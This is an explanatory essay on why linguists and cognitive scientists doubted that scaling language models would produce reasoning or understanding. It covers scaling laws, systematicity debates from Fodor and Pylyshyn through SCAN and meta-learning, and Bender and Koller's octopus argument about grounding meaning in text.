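# Theory-driven doubt that scaling neural networks would yield reasoning and language understanding

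## What is scaling, and why did many researchers doubt it?

Scaling means improving a neural network by enlarging the model, its training data and its computation while keeping the method much the same. Its best-known products are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. Before 2022, many linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers expected these models to stop improving well short of reasoning or understanding language. Some based this on budgets or benchmark scores. Others held theories of language, mind or learning which implied that this kind of system could not reason or understand language at any size. Doubts of this second kind are theory-driven, and the oldest predate the models by decades.

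### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It is trained on unlabeled text, without being given a grammar. A program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that it would give that token a higher probability. The parameters are the numbers inside the network that determine its output, and a large model has billions of them.

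This first, general round of training is called pretraining. Until 2020, researchers usually followed it with fine-tuning, a second round on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Prompting skips fine-tuning. The user describes the task in ordinary words and may add some worked examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its parameters. A prompt with no examples is called "zero-shot", and one with several, typically ten to a hundred in the early experiments, is called "few-shot".

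Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of network Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer weighs how much each part of a passage matters to every other part, which helps it work out what "it" refers to, for instance. It also processes the tokens in parallel, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. On familiar topics, it could write a coherent page of prose about half the time. It could also answer questions, summarize and translate a little, though far less well than specialized systems. Its failures included repetition and stories about fires burning under water. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reported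 that the model achieved the best results to date on seven of eight language-modelling datasets but still underfit its training text, meaning that the text contained more than a network of that size had learned.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but raised the parameter count more than a hundredfold, to 175 billion. The training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The workshop's participants found it remarkable that new abilities came merely from scale. GPT-3's main novelty was its ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes as mostly absent in GPT-2.

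With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so the model was not simply looking up answers. On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, it scored 65%, against an average of 57% among applicants. But it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, and it could not spell words backwards.

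Many researchers at first saw GPT-3 as a huge expense for moderate gains in benchmark scores. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that "A Disappointing Paper" had been the consensus. People who got to use the model often changed their minds quickly. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he had tried some logic questions on GPT-3 to show his group that it was a party trick. After several attempts, he had to report that it was "much more than a party trick".

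### What the scaling laws predicted

OpenAI had reason to expect gains from a larger model. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how prediction improves with size, using models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion. Their yardstick was the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N through a power law:

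L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with one billion parameters and about 1.99 for one with ten billion. The ratio is 10 to the power −0.076, or 0.84, so making a model of any size ten times larger lowers its loss by about 16%. Between the two example models, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rises from roughly 9% to 14%. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes a model some 9,000 times larger, but they diminish predictably, and this predictability was the attraction. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation, and when Brown and colleagues extended the computation trend by two more orders of magnitude, they saw at most a slight departure from it.

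The laws had known limits. The loss has to level off somewhere, because no reader can fully predict what a writer will put next. Kaplan and colleagues also had no theory of why the curves took this shape, so it was hard to know how far to trust them. Their advice to grow models much faster than data turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the earlier advice left early models under-trained. A partial theory arrived only recently. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used statistical properties of the text to predict the exponent for the case where data is the bottleneck.

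### Why a falling loss did not say which abilities would appear

The loss is an average over everything in the text, most of which is easy to predict, so a skill can matter a great deal to people and barely change the loss. Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, yet always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing at random, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is another unit of loss).

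An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to forecast than conditions on a particular day. Their clearest case was GPT-3's three-digit addition. Models below 6 billion parameters got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen almost no sign of the ability across several orders of magnitude of scale.

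Researchers have since narrowed this gap but not closed it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance plateaus with scale on some tasks and gets worse on others. However, their method, a neural network trained on the records of earlier models, predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about two percentage points.

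So in 2020 a person could accept the measured loss curves and still deny that further scaling would produce reasoning. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* set out the enthusiasts' argument, which began from continued improvement in the loss, but it predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The curves could not settle the disagreement, so people on both sides relied on their views about what prediction requires.

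### The case for scaling

Supporters of scaling take their historical argument from *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) claimed that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use increasingly cheap computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps at first, and satisfies the researcher, but later hinders progress. His argument generalizes from a few fields and does not imply that any particular method, including next-word prediction, will scale.

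Branwen's version of the strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He argued that learning to predict text could be enough to produce such behavior. Early in training, a model learns letter frequencies and spelling, then which words go together, then grammar. Once it has made these easy improvements, further improvement has to come from cases where a good guess depends on knowing, for example, who is still alive in the story or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. On this view, a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to have learned whatever people use to do it.

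Branwen had never found this convincing before GPT-3. He thought the last improvements might need more text than exists, vastly larger models, or a different architecture. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that the new abilities would appear where they did. He also described a weaker hypothesis, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, that scale matters but researchers must first discover the right algorithms piece by piece.

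Even Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or images. Then and later, researchers could be confident in scaling without being confident in next-word prediction alone.

### Two traditions

Much of the doubt came from the symbolic tradition, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Its central figure in linguistics is Noam Chomsky, who proposed in 1957 that a set of formal rules could generate the well-formed sentences of a language. In AI, the tradition produced programs such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), which held simple conversations using many hand-written rules. The drawback of this approach is that people have to write the rules, but each rule applies to any words of the right type, so a program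 that can handle "John saw Mary" can also handle "Mary saw John".

Connectionists start instead from networks of simple units, which store knowledge in the strengths of their connections and learn by adjusting them. For language, they drew on a statistical idea that the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954, that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words that appear around it. By 2013, networks could turn each word into a list of numbers such that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". But as Millière and Buckner point out, averaging these lists to represent a phrase discarded word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" had the same representation. Later networks, including transformers, do account for word order.

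The two camps disagreed about how much should be built into a learner before it sees data. Inductive bias is whatever in a learner's design makes it favor some generalizations over others. Every learner has some; an image network built on convolutions, for example, checks for the same patterns in every part of a picture. The transformer has very little bias that is specific to language. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that one of its inventors almost boasted about this in an early talk. The skeptical academics in the room concluded that it was "all just hacks".

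### The theoretical objections and the other doubts

The first theoretical objection concerns compositionality, the property that the meaning of a whole is determined by its parts and how they are combined. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human thought recombines its parts systematically, and that connectionist networks are not guaranteed to do so unless they implement a symbol system.

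A second objection is that meaning depends on symbol grounding, the connection between symbols and the things in the world they stand for. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a system that receives only text never gets that connection.

The third reason for doubt comes from the study of how children acquire language. Children master grammar from far less data than a language model needs, which many linguists take as a sign of built-in structure. On this view, a network without that structure should need impractical amounts of data or learn the wrong generalizations.

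Many doubts about scaling did not depend on theory. Shortly before GPT-3, critics observed that doubling model size had added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68% to 86%. Cost was another reason for doubt, since one estimate put GPT-3's training at around five million dollars and further scaling would multiply that. Some researchers had also seen earlier methods go out of fashion. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, recalled his research team dismissing transformers in 2017 as "a flash in the pan".

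A doubt based on a trend should give way when the next model breaks the trend, but someone who doubted on theoretical grounds may keep the theory and change only what they expect models to do. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told Quanta Magazine that he still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of language processing, but he had not realized that the wrong model, with enough data, "could do amazing things". Few people separated theory from expectation so clearly, and recollections from 2025 are an imperfect guide to what anyone believed in 2019. Sam Bowman, who helped run the field's main benchmarks, remembers a background assumption that transformers would not get much better than Google's 2018 model BERT "without new breakthroughs". That assumption could have come from theory, habit, or both.

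### Chronology, 1988–2022

- 1988: Fodor and Pylyshyn publish their critique of connectionism.
- Summer 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer.
- October 2018: Google releases BERT, which breaks records on many language benchmarks.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- March 2019: Sutton publishes "The Bitter Lesson".
- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
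- May 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, and opens limited access soon afterwards.
- July 2020: Bender and Koller present the octopus argument.
- March 2021: Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which asks whether language models can be too big.
- Summer 2022: language researchers survey their own field on scaling, linguistic structure and other disputed questions.
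- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.

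## Can neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways?

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property of minds systematicity and based their case against neural networks on it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They wanted to know what explains it. Later researchers asked the more practical question of whether a network could behave systematically at all, and in 2018 the answer seemed to be no. Work on the two questions has since had different results, and people who say that networks have or have not "solved systematicity" are often talking about only one of them.

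### The 1988 argument

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, defended what they called the Classical view, on which a thought has parts in the way a sentence does. The thought that John loves the girl contains symbols for John, for loving and for the girl, and mental operations respond to how those symbols fit together. Connectionist networks also had units that stood for things. But one unit could only excite or inhibit another. No unit was a part of another. The argument goes like this:

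1. Thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The Classical view explains it. If both thoughts consist of the same parts, a mind that can assemble one has what it needs for the other.
4. Connectionism does not explain it. If thoughts have no parts, each is a separate item on a list, and a list can contain any items at all.
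5. A network could still be systematic by implementing a Classical symbol system. But then the symbols explain the systematicity, and the network explains only how a brain or machine realizes the symbols.
6. So connectionism either fails as a theory of the mind or offers no alternative to the Classical one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn chose systematicity because an older argument had stalled. Chomsky had argued that people can understand indefinitely many sentences, which requires rules. Connectionists denied that human language is unbounded, pointing out that people get lost in sentences as short as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on language being unbounded. A tourist with a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is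 in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought inference was systematic too, so that anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence naming four people, can also infer it from one naming three.

Most of the dispute was about whether connectionism leaves thoughts without parts. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading connectionist, had proposed using one unit for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that the shared word in the two labels has no effect on the network, and that nothing in the theory makes these units more closely related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this merely stipulates systematicity. The theory would still need a mechanism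 that makes every mind systematic, and the only one they knew of was Classical architecture.

They conceded, however, that a network can implement a symbol system. They had no objection to networks as a theory of the hardware, and they knew that any computer can be built from simple threshold units. So their argument does not imply that a network must behave unsystematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language that has only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four gives perfect behavior and is probably the most efficient way to store such a small language. But if every speaker knows exactly these four, the list does not explain why nobody knows only three.

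Fodor and Pylyshyn came closest to a forecast in their conclusion. They guessed that networks might account for mental processes that amount to drawing statistical inferences, but they doubted that much of cognition worked that way.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, accepted that systematicity needed explaining and tried to explain it without a Classical symbol system. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, a review of the whole debate, describe his method, the tensor product. It gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), called a filler, and gives each grammatical role a vector too. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role produces a grid that binds the two together. Adding up the grids gives a representation of the sentence. Leaving the verb aside, "John saw Mary" becomes:

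S = John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ patient

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), agent is (0.6, 0.8) and patient is (0.8, −0.6). The sum for "John saw Mary" is a grid whose rows are (3, −1) and (2, 1). We can find who did the seeing by multiplying each row by the agent vector, number by number, and adding the results. The first row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or John. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles. "Mary saw John" uses the same four vectors with the fillers swapped, so a network that can represent one sentence can represent the other.

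No number in the grid belongs to John alone, so Smolensky could say that his networks had constituents without having Classical ones. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that constituents which are not present in the representation cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain how the mind works. McLaughlin was still presenting the same dilemma in *Systematicity redux* (2009). A further, practical problem was that Smolensky had shown how a network could represent structure, but not how it could learn to do so from data.

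Others attacked the argument's logic. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1993 that, because it relies on basic features of all networks, it would show that even networks that implement a symbol system are unsystematic, which Fodor and Pylyshyn did not believe. Robert Hadley pointed out in 1997 that one can program a symbol system to be unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but reply that symbol systems are systematic by default and that the programmer has to add a special rule to prevent it, such as one that allows the symbol "a" only in first position. This reply rescues the argument but weakens its conclusion from the claim that networks cannot explain systematicity to the claim that they are not systematic by default. If some ordinary kind of training reliably made networks systematic, they too would be systematic by default.

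In the early 1990s nobody could cite an example of such training. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that people had proposed quite a few networks as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether the networks met it. *Systematicity* compared people with two widely used types of network and found that the networks generalized less well, though tensor networks overcame this limitation.

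### From explanation to prediction

It is hard to test a theory about what explains behavior by looking at behavior. The philosopher Gareth Evans had suggested a way in a 1981 paper. His example was a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. A speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, or might have learned each sentence separately. A tester could find out which by teaching the speaker a new name in a single sentence, then checking whether they understand it with the other nine predicates.

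The psychologist Gary Marcus used this sort of reasoning to criticize neural networks in 1998. According to Russin and colleagues, he predicted that networks would do worse than people on tasks that require extrapolating beyond the training examples, even if they interpolated well between them. In a standard illustration, a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from even examples only, all of which end in 0. A person who has copied 1010 and 0110 can easily copy 1111. In a simple network, the unit for the last digit has only been trained to output 0, and what the other units learned about copying does not carry over to it, so it outputs 0 again.

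Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist, and Marco Baroni, a linguist, built the best-known test of this kind in 2018. Their task, SCAN, consists of about 20,000 commands in simplified English, each with a correct sequence of actions. The hardest version for networks kept one verb, "jump", out of every training command except the bare word:

| Command | Correct actions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | training |
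| walk twice | WALK WALK | training |
| walk left | TURN_LEFT WALK | training |
| jump | JUMP | training |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | test |

A learner that knows what "jump" means and has worked out what "twice" does to "walk" and "look" has enough information to understand "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and test at random, their networks scored almost perfectly, but on the "jump" version they got about 1.2% right. Lake and Baroni also tested whether networks trained on short sequences could produce longer ones.

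These were recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. Transformers also did much worse on compositional tests than on random ones, though the performance of convolutional networks dropped less. COGS (2020), by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, used a task closer to ordinary language. Networks had to translate English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences put familiar words into unfamiliar roles. Standard networks failed to generalize on this task too. People, by contrast, did well on a modified version of SCAN.

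The results fitted the 1998 prediction. But each of these networks started from random parameters and learned only from the task's examples. The command "jump" on its own gives such a network only weak evidence that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "look", whereas any person who takes the test has spoken a language for years. The scores therefore showed what standard networks do after narrow training, but the argument about scaling was about networks trained on a large part of the web.

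### How SCAN fell

The earliest fixes changed the network's design. One neurosymbolic system, which joined a network to explicit symbolic machinery, used the network to infer SCAN's rules from a few examples, then wrote them out as a program. It was nearly perfect on the compositional test. This result did not count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, because the system combined parts using symbols that its designers had built in.

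Jacob Russin and colleagues (2020) designed a network without symbols that split its processing into two streams. One stream decides which word of the command to attend to next, and the other turns the current word into an action. For "jump twice", the attention stream can repeat the routine it learned from "walk twice", and the translation stream has already learned JUMP from the command "jump" on its own. Each stream can therefore reuse what it learned, even though the combination is new. This network scored 78.4% on the "jump" test, and a related design that added noise, among other small changes, reached 98.8%. So a modest inductive bias was enough for this test. But researchers have struggled to scale specialized designs to general language modeling, where plain transformers with enormous training sets have been more successful.

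Language models then made the question of design less pressing, because they can attempt SCAN with only a few examples in the prompt. A GPT-3 model called code-davinci-002 got 16.7% right on a compositional version of SCAN with an ordinary prompt, and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022. This method breaks a long command into shorter ones and has the model translate them from easiest to hardest, using earlier answers to build later ones.

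A skeptic can fairly object that the people who wrote the prompt did part of the composing, since they showed the model how to take a command apart. An ability that depends so heavily on the prompt may also be fragile. Russin and colleagues reply that human performance also depends on instructions and familiar content. But the model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so it already had whatever it needed to apply SCAN's rules almost without error when it was scoring 16.7%. The lower score greatly understated what the model could do.

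### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023, keeping a standard transformer but changing its training tasks. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on a long series of small made-up languages. In each one, a few nonsense words stand for colored discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. The network receives several worked examples and a new string to translate in one input. Because every language assigns the words differently, the network can't rely on memorizing what "fep" means and has to infer the rules from the examples. After training, it does so with its parameters frozen.

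The network was nearly perfect on new languages of the same kind, and Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They acknowledged that the network could not handle new kinds of problems. They also gave their task to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which got 58% right.

Goodale and Mascarenhas, cognitive scientists in Paris, published their rebuttal in June 2026. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the main test language and its worked examples, generated 100 new strings to translate, and ran each string under every assignment of words to colors. A systematic learner should do equally well whichever nonsense word means "yellow". The network solved 51 strings under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

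They looked closely at one failure. With the nonsense words translated, the string is "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Thrice" repeats the color before it three times, "surround" puts the first color on both sides of the second, and "after" swaps whatever is on either side of it. The right answer is three blues, then red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the worked examples were shuffled. Accepting a different but defensible grouping of the words raises these figures to 70% and 86%. One color appeared in the examples only by itself. With the examples in their original order, accuracy was 62% when that color was green and 16% when it was yellow.

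Lake and Baroni had tested almost the same string, with blue in place of red, and the network got it right. That string was easier than it looks, because the intended grouping and the main alternative both produce six blues.

The other failures involved counting. During training, operations had produced between two and eight discs. When Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with other numbers, the network could not learn to repeat a color nine times or just once, which only requires giving the color back. It even failed to copy answers of these lengths from the worked examples. The researchers then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. One that had practiced repeating a color three and five times, but not four, could not reliably repeat a color four times.

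The failure at nine is weaker evidence than it seems. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, note that Lake and Baroni's setup limits answers to eight discs, and that transformers are known to struggle with length in other tasks, such as multi-digit multiplication. The failures at one and four are harder to explain away. Someone who understood how to repeat a thing n times would not fail at a number in the middle of the range and succeed on either side of it. This pattern is very close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible, a mind that can infer that John went to the store from a sentence naming two people or four, but not from one naming three.

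Woydt and colleagues had already found that, when the arbitrary labels were ignored, 179 of the 200 validation languages reused a combination of rules from the 100,000 training languages. The network could therefore have succeeded partly by recognizing old combinations. On its worst language it got 41% right, mostly because it confused "twice" with "thrice". Woydt and colleagues blamed this on the network answering in one step, without being able to check a guessed rule against the examples. They regarded reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, as an important advance toward overcoming this limitation.

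Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with generic designs neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity. They make a convincing case that the network they tested doesn't behave systematically. A conclusion about neural networks in general goes well beyond their experiments, which used a small transformer with a vocabulary of a few nonsense words and colors. Their evidence about large language models is the 58% score for GPT-4, a model from early 2023 that predates reasoning models, so it is weak evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would score. Nobody in this exchange tested people on the new strings. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would manage them, which is plausible, especially for repeating something four times.

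### More data or more varied data?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied what training must contain to make a network systematic. They used images so that they could control exactly which combinations a network received. They trained image classifiers to name two properties of an object, such as its color and shape, and tested them on pairings that had never occurred in training. When each property had three values, and each value appeared in two of its three possible pairings during training, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairings but much worse on new ones. Accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell by about 78% on the new pairings.

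Adding more images of the same pairings barely helped. With four times as much data, accuracy on new pairings was still 60 to 80% lower than on old ones. But this experiment was an extreme case, because each value appeared in only one pairing. If every circle is red and every red thing is a circle, a network can't learn from any number of pictures whether "circle" refers to the shape or the color. Adding more pairings did help, and once training covered more than three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets.

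Uselis and colleagues also looked at what changed inside the networks. With enough variety, a network's internal vector for an object came close to being a sum of one vector for its color and another for its shape:

u(blue square) ≈ u(blue) + u(square)

When this holds exactly, the vector for a new combination can be calculated from the vectors for familiar ones. The vector for a red square, minus the one for a red circle, plus the one for a blue circle, equals the vector for a blue square. They proved that in this ideal case, if the vectors for the separate values are sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough for a simple classifier to get every remaining pairing right. Nobody designed these networks to have parts that recombine, but such parts appeared when the training data made them useful.

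Large pretrained image models had some of this structure. CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% on certain properties, but no model was perfect, and all improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more varied pairings. Gaps in web data may be part of the reason. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most combinations of common adjectives and nouns never occur, including plausible ones such as "melted apple". These experiments tested recognition rather than image generation, which became the subject of a public bet, and their results do not transfer directly to text. They count against the simplest argument for scaling, that more data of any kind is enough. Bigger datasets are usually more varied, so scaling can still help, but the benefit then comes from the variety rather than the size.

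### Behavior and explanation

Neural networks without built-in symbols can recombine familiar parts, so the strong form of the doubt was wrong as a prediction about behavior. They have done so even on the test that researchers designed to show that they could not. Language models also use words that a user has just invented, and write programs that combine known functions in new ways. A weaker claim has held up much better: nothing about a neural network guarantees systematic behavior, and gaps in training can leave gaps in the same places in what the network can do. Even a network trained specifically to be systematic had such gaps. But the weaker claim is of little use for forecasting AI progress, because the gaps could still shrink as training broadens.

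The explanatory claim holds up better, though not as well as Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest. High scores alone do not answer it, as the four-sentence language shows. But Russin and colleagues now offer a candidate for the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn said was missing. They suggest that predicting varied text amounts to practice on a vast number of small tasks, some of which require combining new elements on the spot, so training favors networks that have learned a general way of doing this. The account explains why systematicity would usually develop, and why it would be uneven where networks had little practice. A pure symbol system would not have this unevenness. Whether people do is an empirical question, and Russin and colleagues think that human generalization may also depend on past experience more than the Classical view allows.

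Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that a successful network must have implemented a symbol system. Russin and colleagues grant that it might have, but deny that it must. Calling a network Classical explains nothing if anything that behaves systematically counts as Classical by definition. If the term instead refers to a particular kind of internal machinery, researchers have to look inside the network to check for it. So far, the machinery they have found tends to resemble the Classical picture in some respects and differ from it in others.

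Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument gave no reason to expect that larger networks would stop improving. They accepted that a network might implement a symbol system and behave as systematically as a person. To predict a plateau, a skeptic also had to assume that training would never produce such a network. Fodor and Pylyshyn offered much less support for that assumption than for their claims about the mind.

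## Can a system trained only on text learn what words mean?

A learner could combine words perfectly and still not know what any of them stands for. Someone who reads "the blicket is under the fep" can infer that the fep is above the blicket, but can't use the sentence to find either one. Some critics of language models argued that every word is like "blicket" or "fep" to a system trained only on text. They also named tasks that such a system should fail, and these predictions have held up much worse than the rest of their argument.

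### From the Chinese dictionary to the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers written Chinese questions by following rule books, though he knows no Chinese. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up the idea and imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. He used the example to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a system can mean something in themselves, and not just to the people who interpret them.

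Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he thought the symbol grounding problem was solvable and wanted neural networks to be part of the solution. In his proposal, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes, a system first learns from its senses to tell objects apart and identify them. This gives it a small vocabulary connected to the world, from which it can build the remaining words. For example, a child who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description.

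Language models are networks, but they lack the sensory part of Harnad's proposal. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, therefore applied his argument to them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, started from three definitions:

- **Form** is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth.
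- **Communicative intent** is what a speaker wants to achieve with an expression. It concerns something outside language, though this may be abstract, such as a bank account.
- **Meaning** is the relation between the two, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to convey the intent i.

Bender and Koller defined understanding an expression as working out what the speaker intends by it. Someone who hears "Open the window!", for example, has to work out which window the speaker wants open. A language model's training data contains expressions but not the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". By their argument, more text would not help, because it would also lack the intents.

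They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. He manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, and A would have discovered the deception at this point, but the bear eats her before she can.

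Given Bender and Koller's definitions, the octopus has clearly not learned meaning. Their separate claim that A would eventually catch him also requires the assumption that nobody can keep giving good answers without learning meaning. They defended this assumption by saying that people constantly have new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But he could also learn general procedures that produce good replies to messages he has never received, just as people learn to add without memorizing every sum.

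### What happened to the paper's own examples

Bender and Koller tried two of their examples on GPT-2. One of its suggestions for dealing with the bear was to punch it with a stick, run to the store and later give the bear all the sticks. When they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", four replies gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and a fifth gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

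This was a prediction about what models could do, and it was already wrong when the paper appeared in July 2020. GPT-3, which was also trained to predict text, had got every two-digit addition right. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reports that Gwern Branwen tried the paper's prompts on GPT-3. The model did the arithmetic and, after some careful prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael was unimpressed by the advice because the example was supposed to require improvisation, and GPT-3's training data probably included similar advice from the National Park Service.

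Chatbots in late 2026 handle the sum, the bear and the catapult easily. But they are a poor test of the argument, because their developers also train them on images and human feedback, and Bender and Koller never denied that a system could learn some meaning from such data. GPT-3's arithmetic is a much smaller achievement but better evidence, because GPT-3 was trained only on text.

The other examples are harder to judge. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They later conceded that this code includes tests that specify a program's expected output, and said that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. They also imagined training a model on text and on photos not matched to the text, and then asking it how many dogs in a photo are jumping. A model that cannot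 take in photos must fail at this task, but its failure does not show what it learned from text.

A fourth test concerned translation. Bender and Koller noted that if models trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation may not require understanding. With this reply available, success at translation could not count against them. Michael warned more generally that a skeptic can always decide that whatever a machine has just done did not require real understanding.

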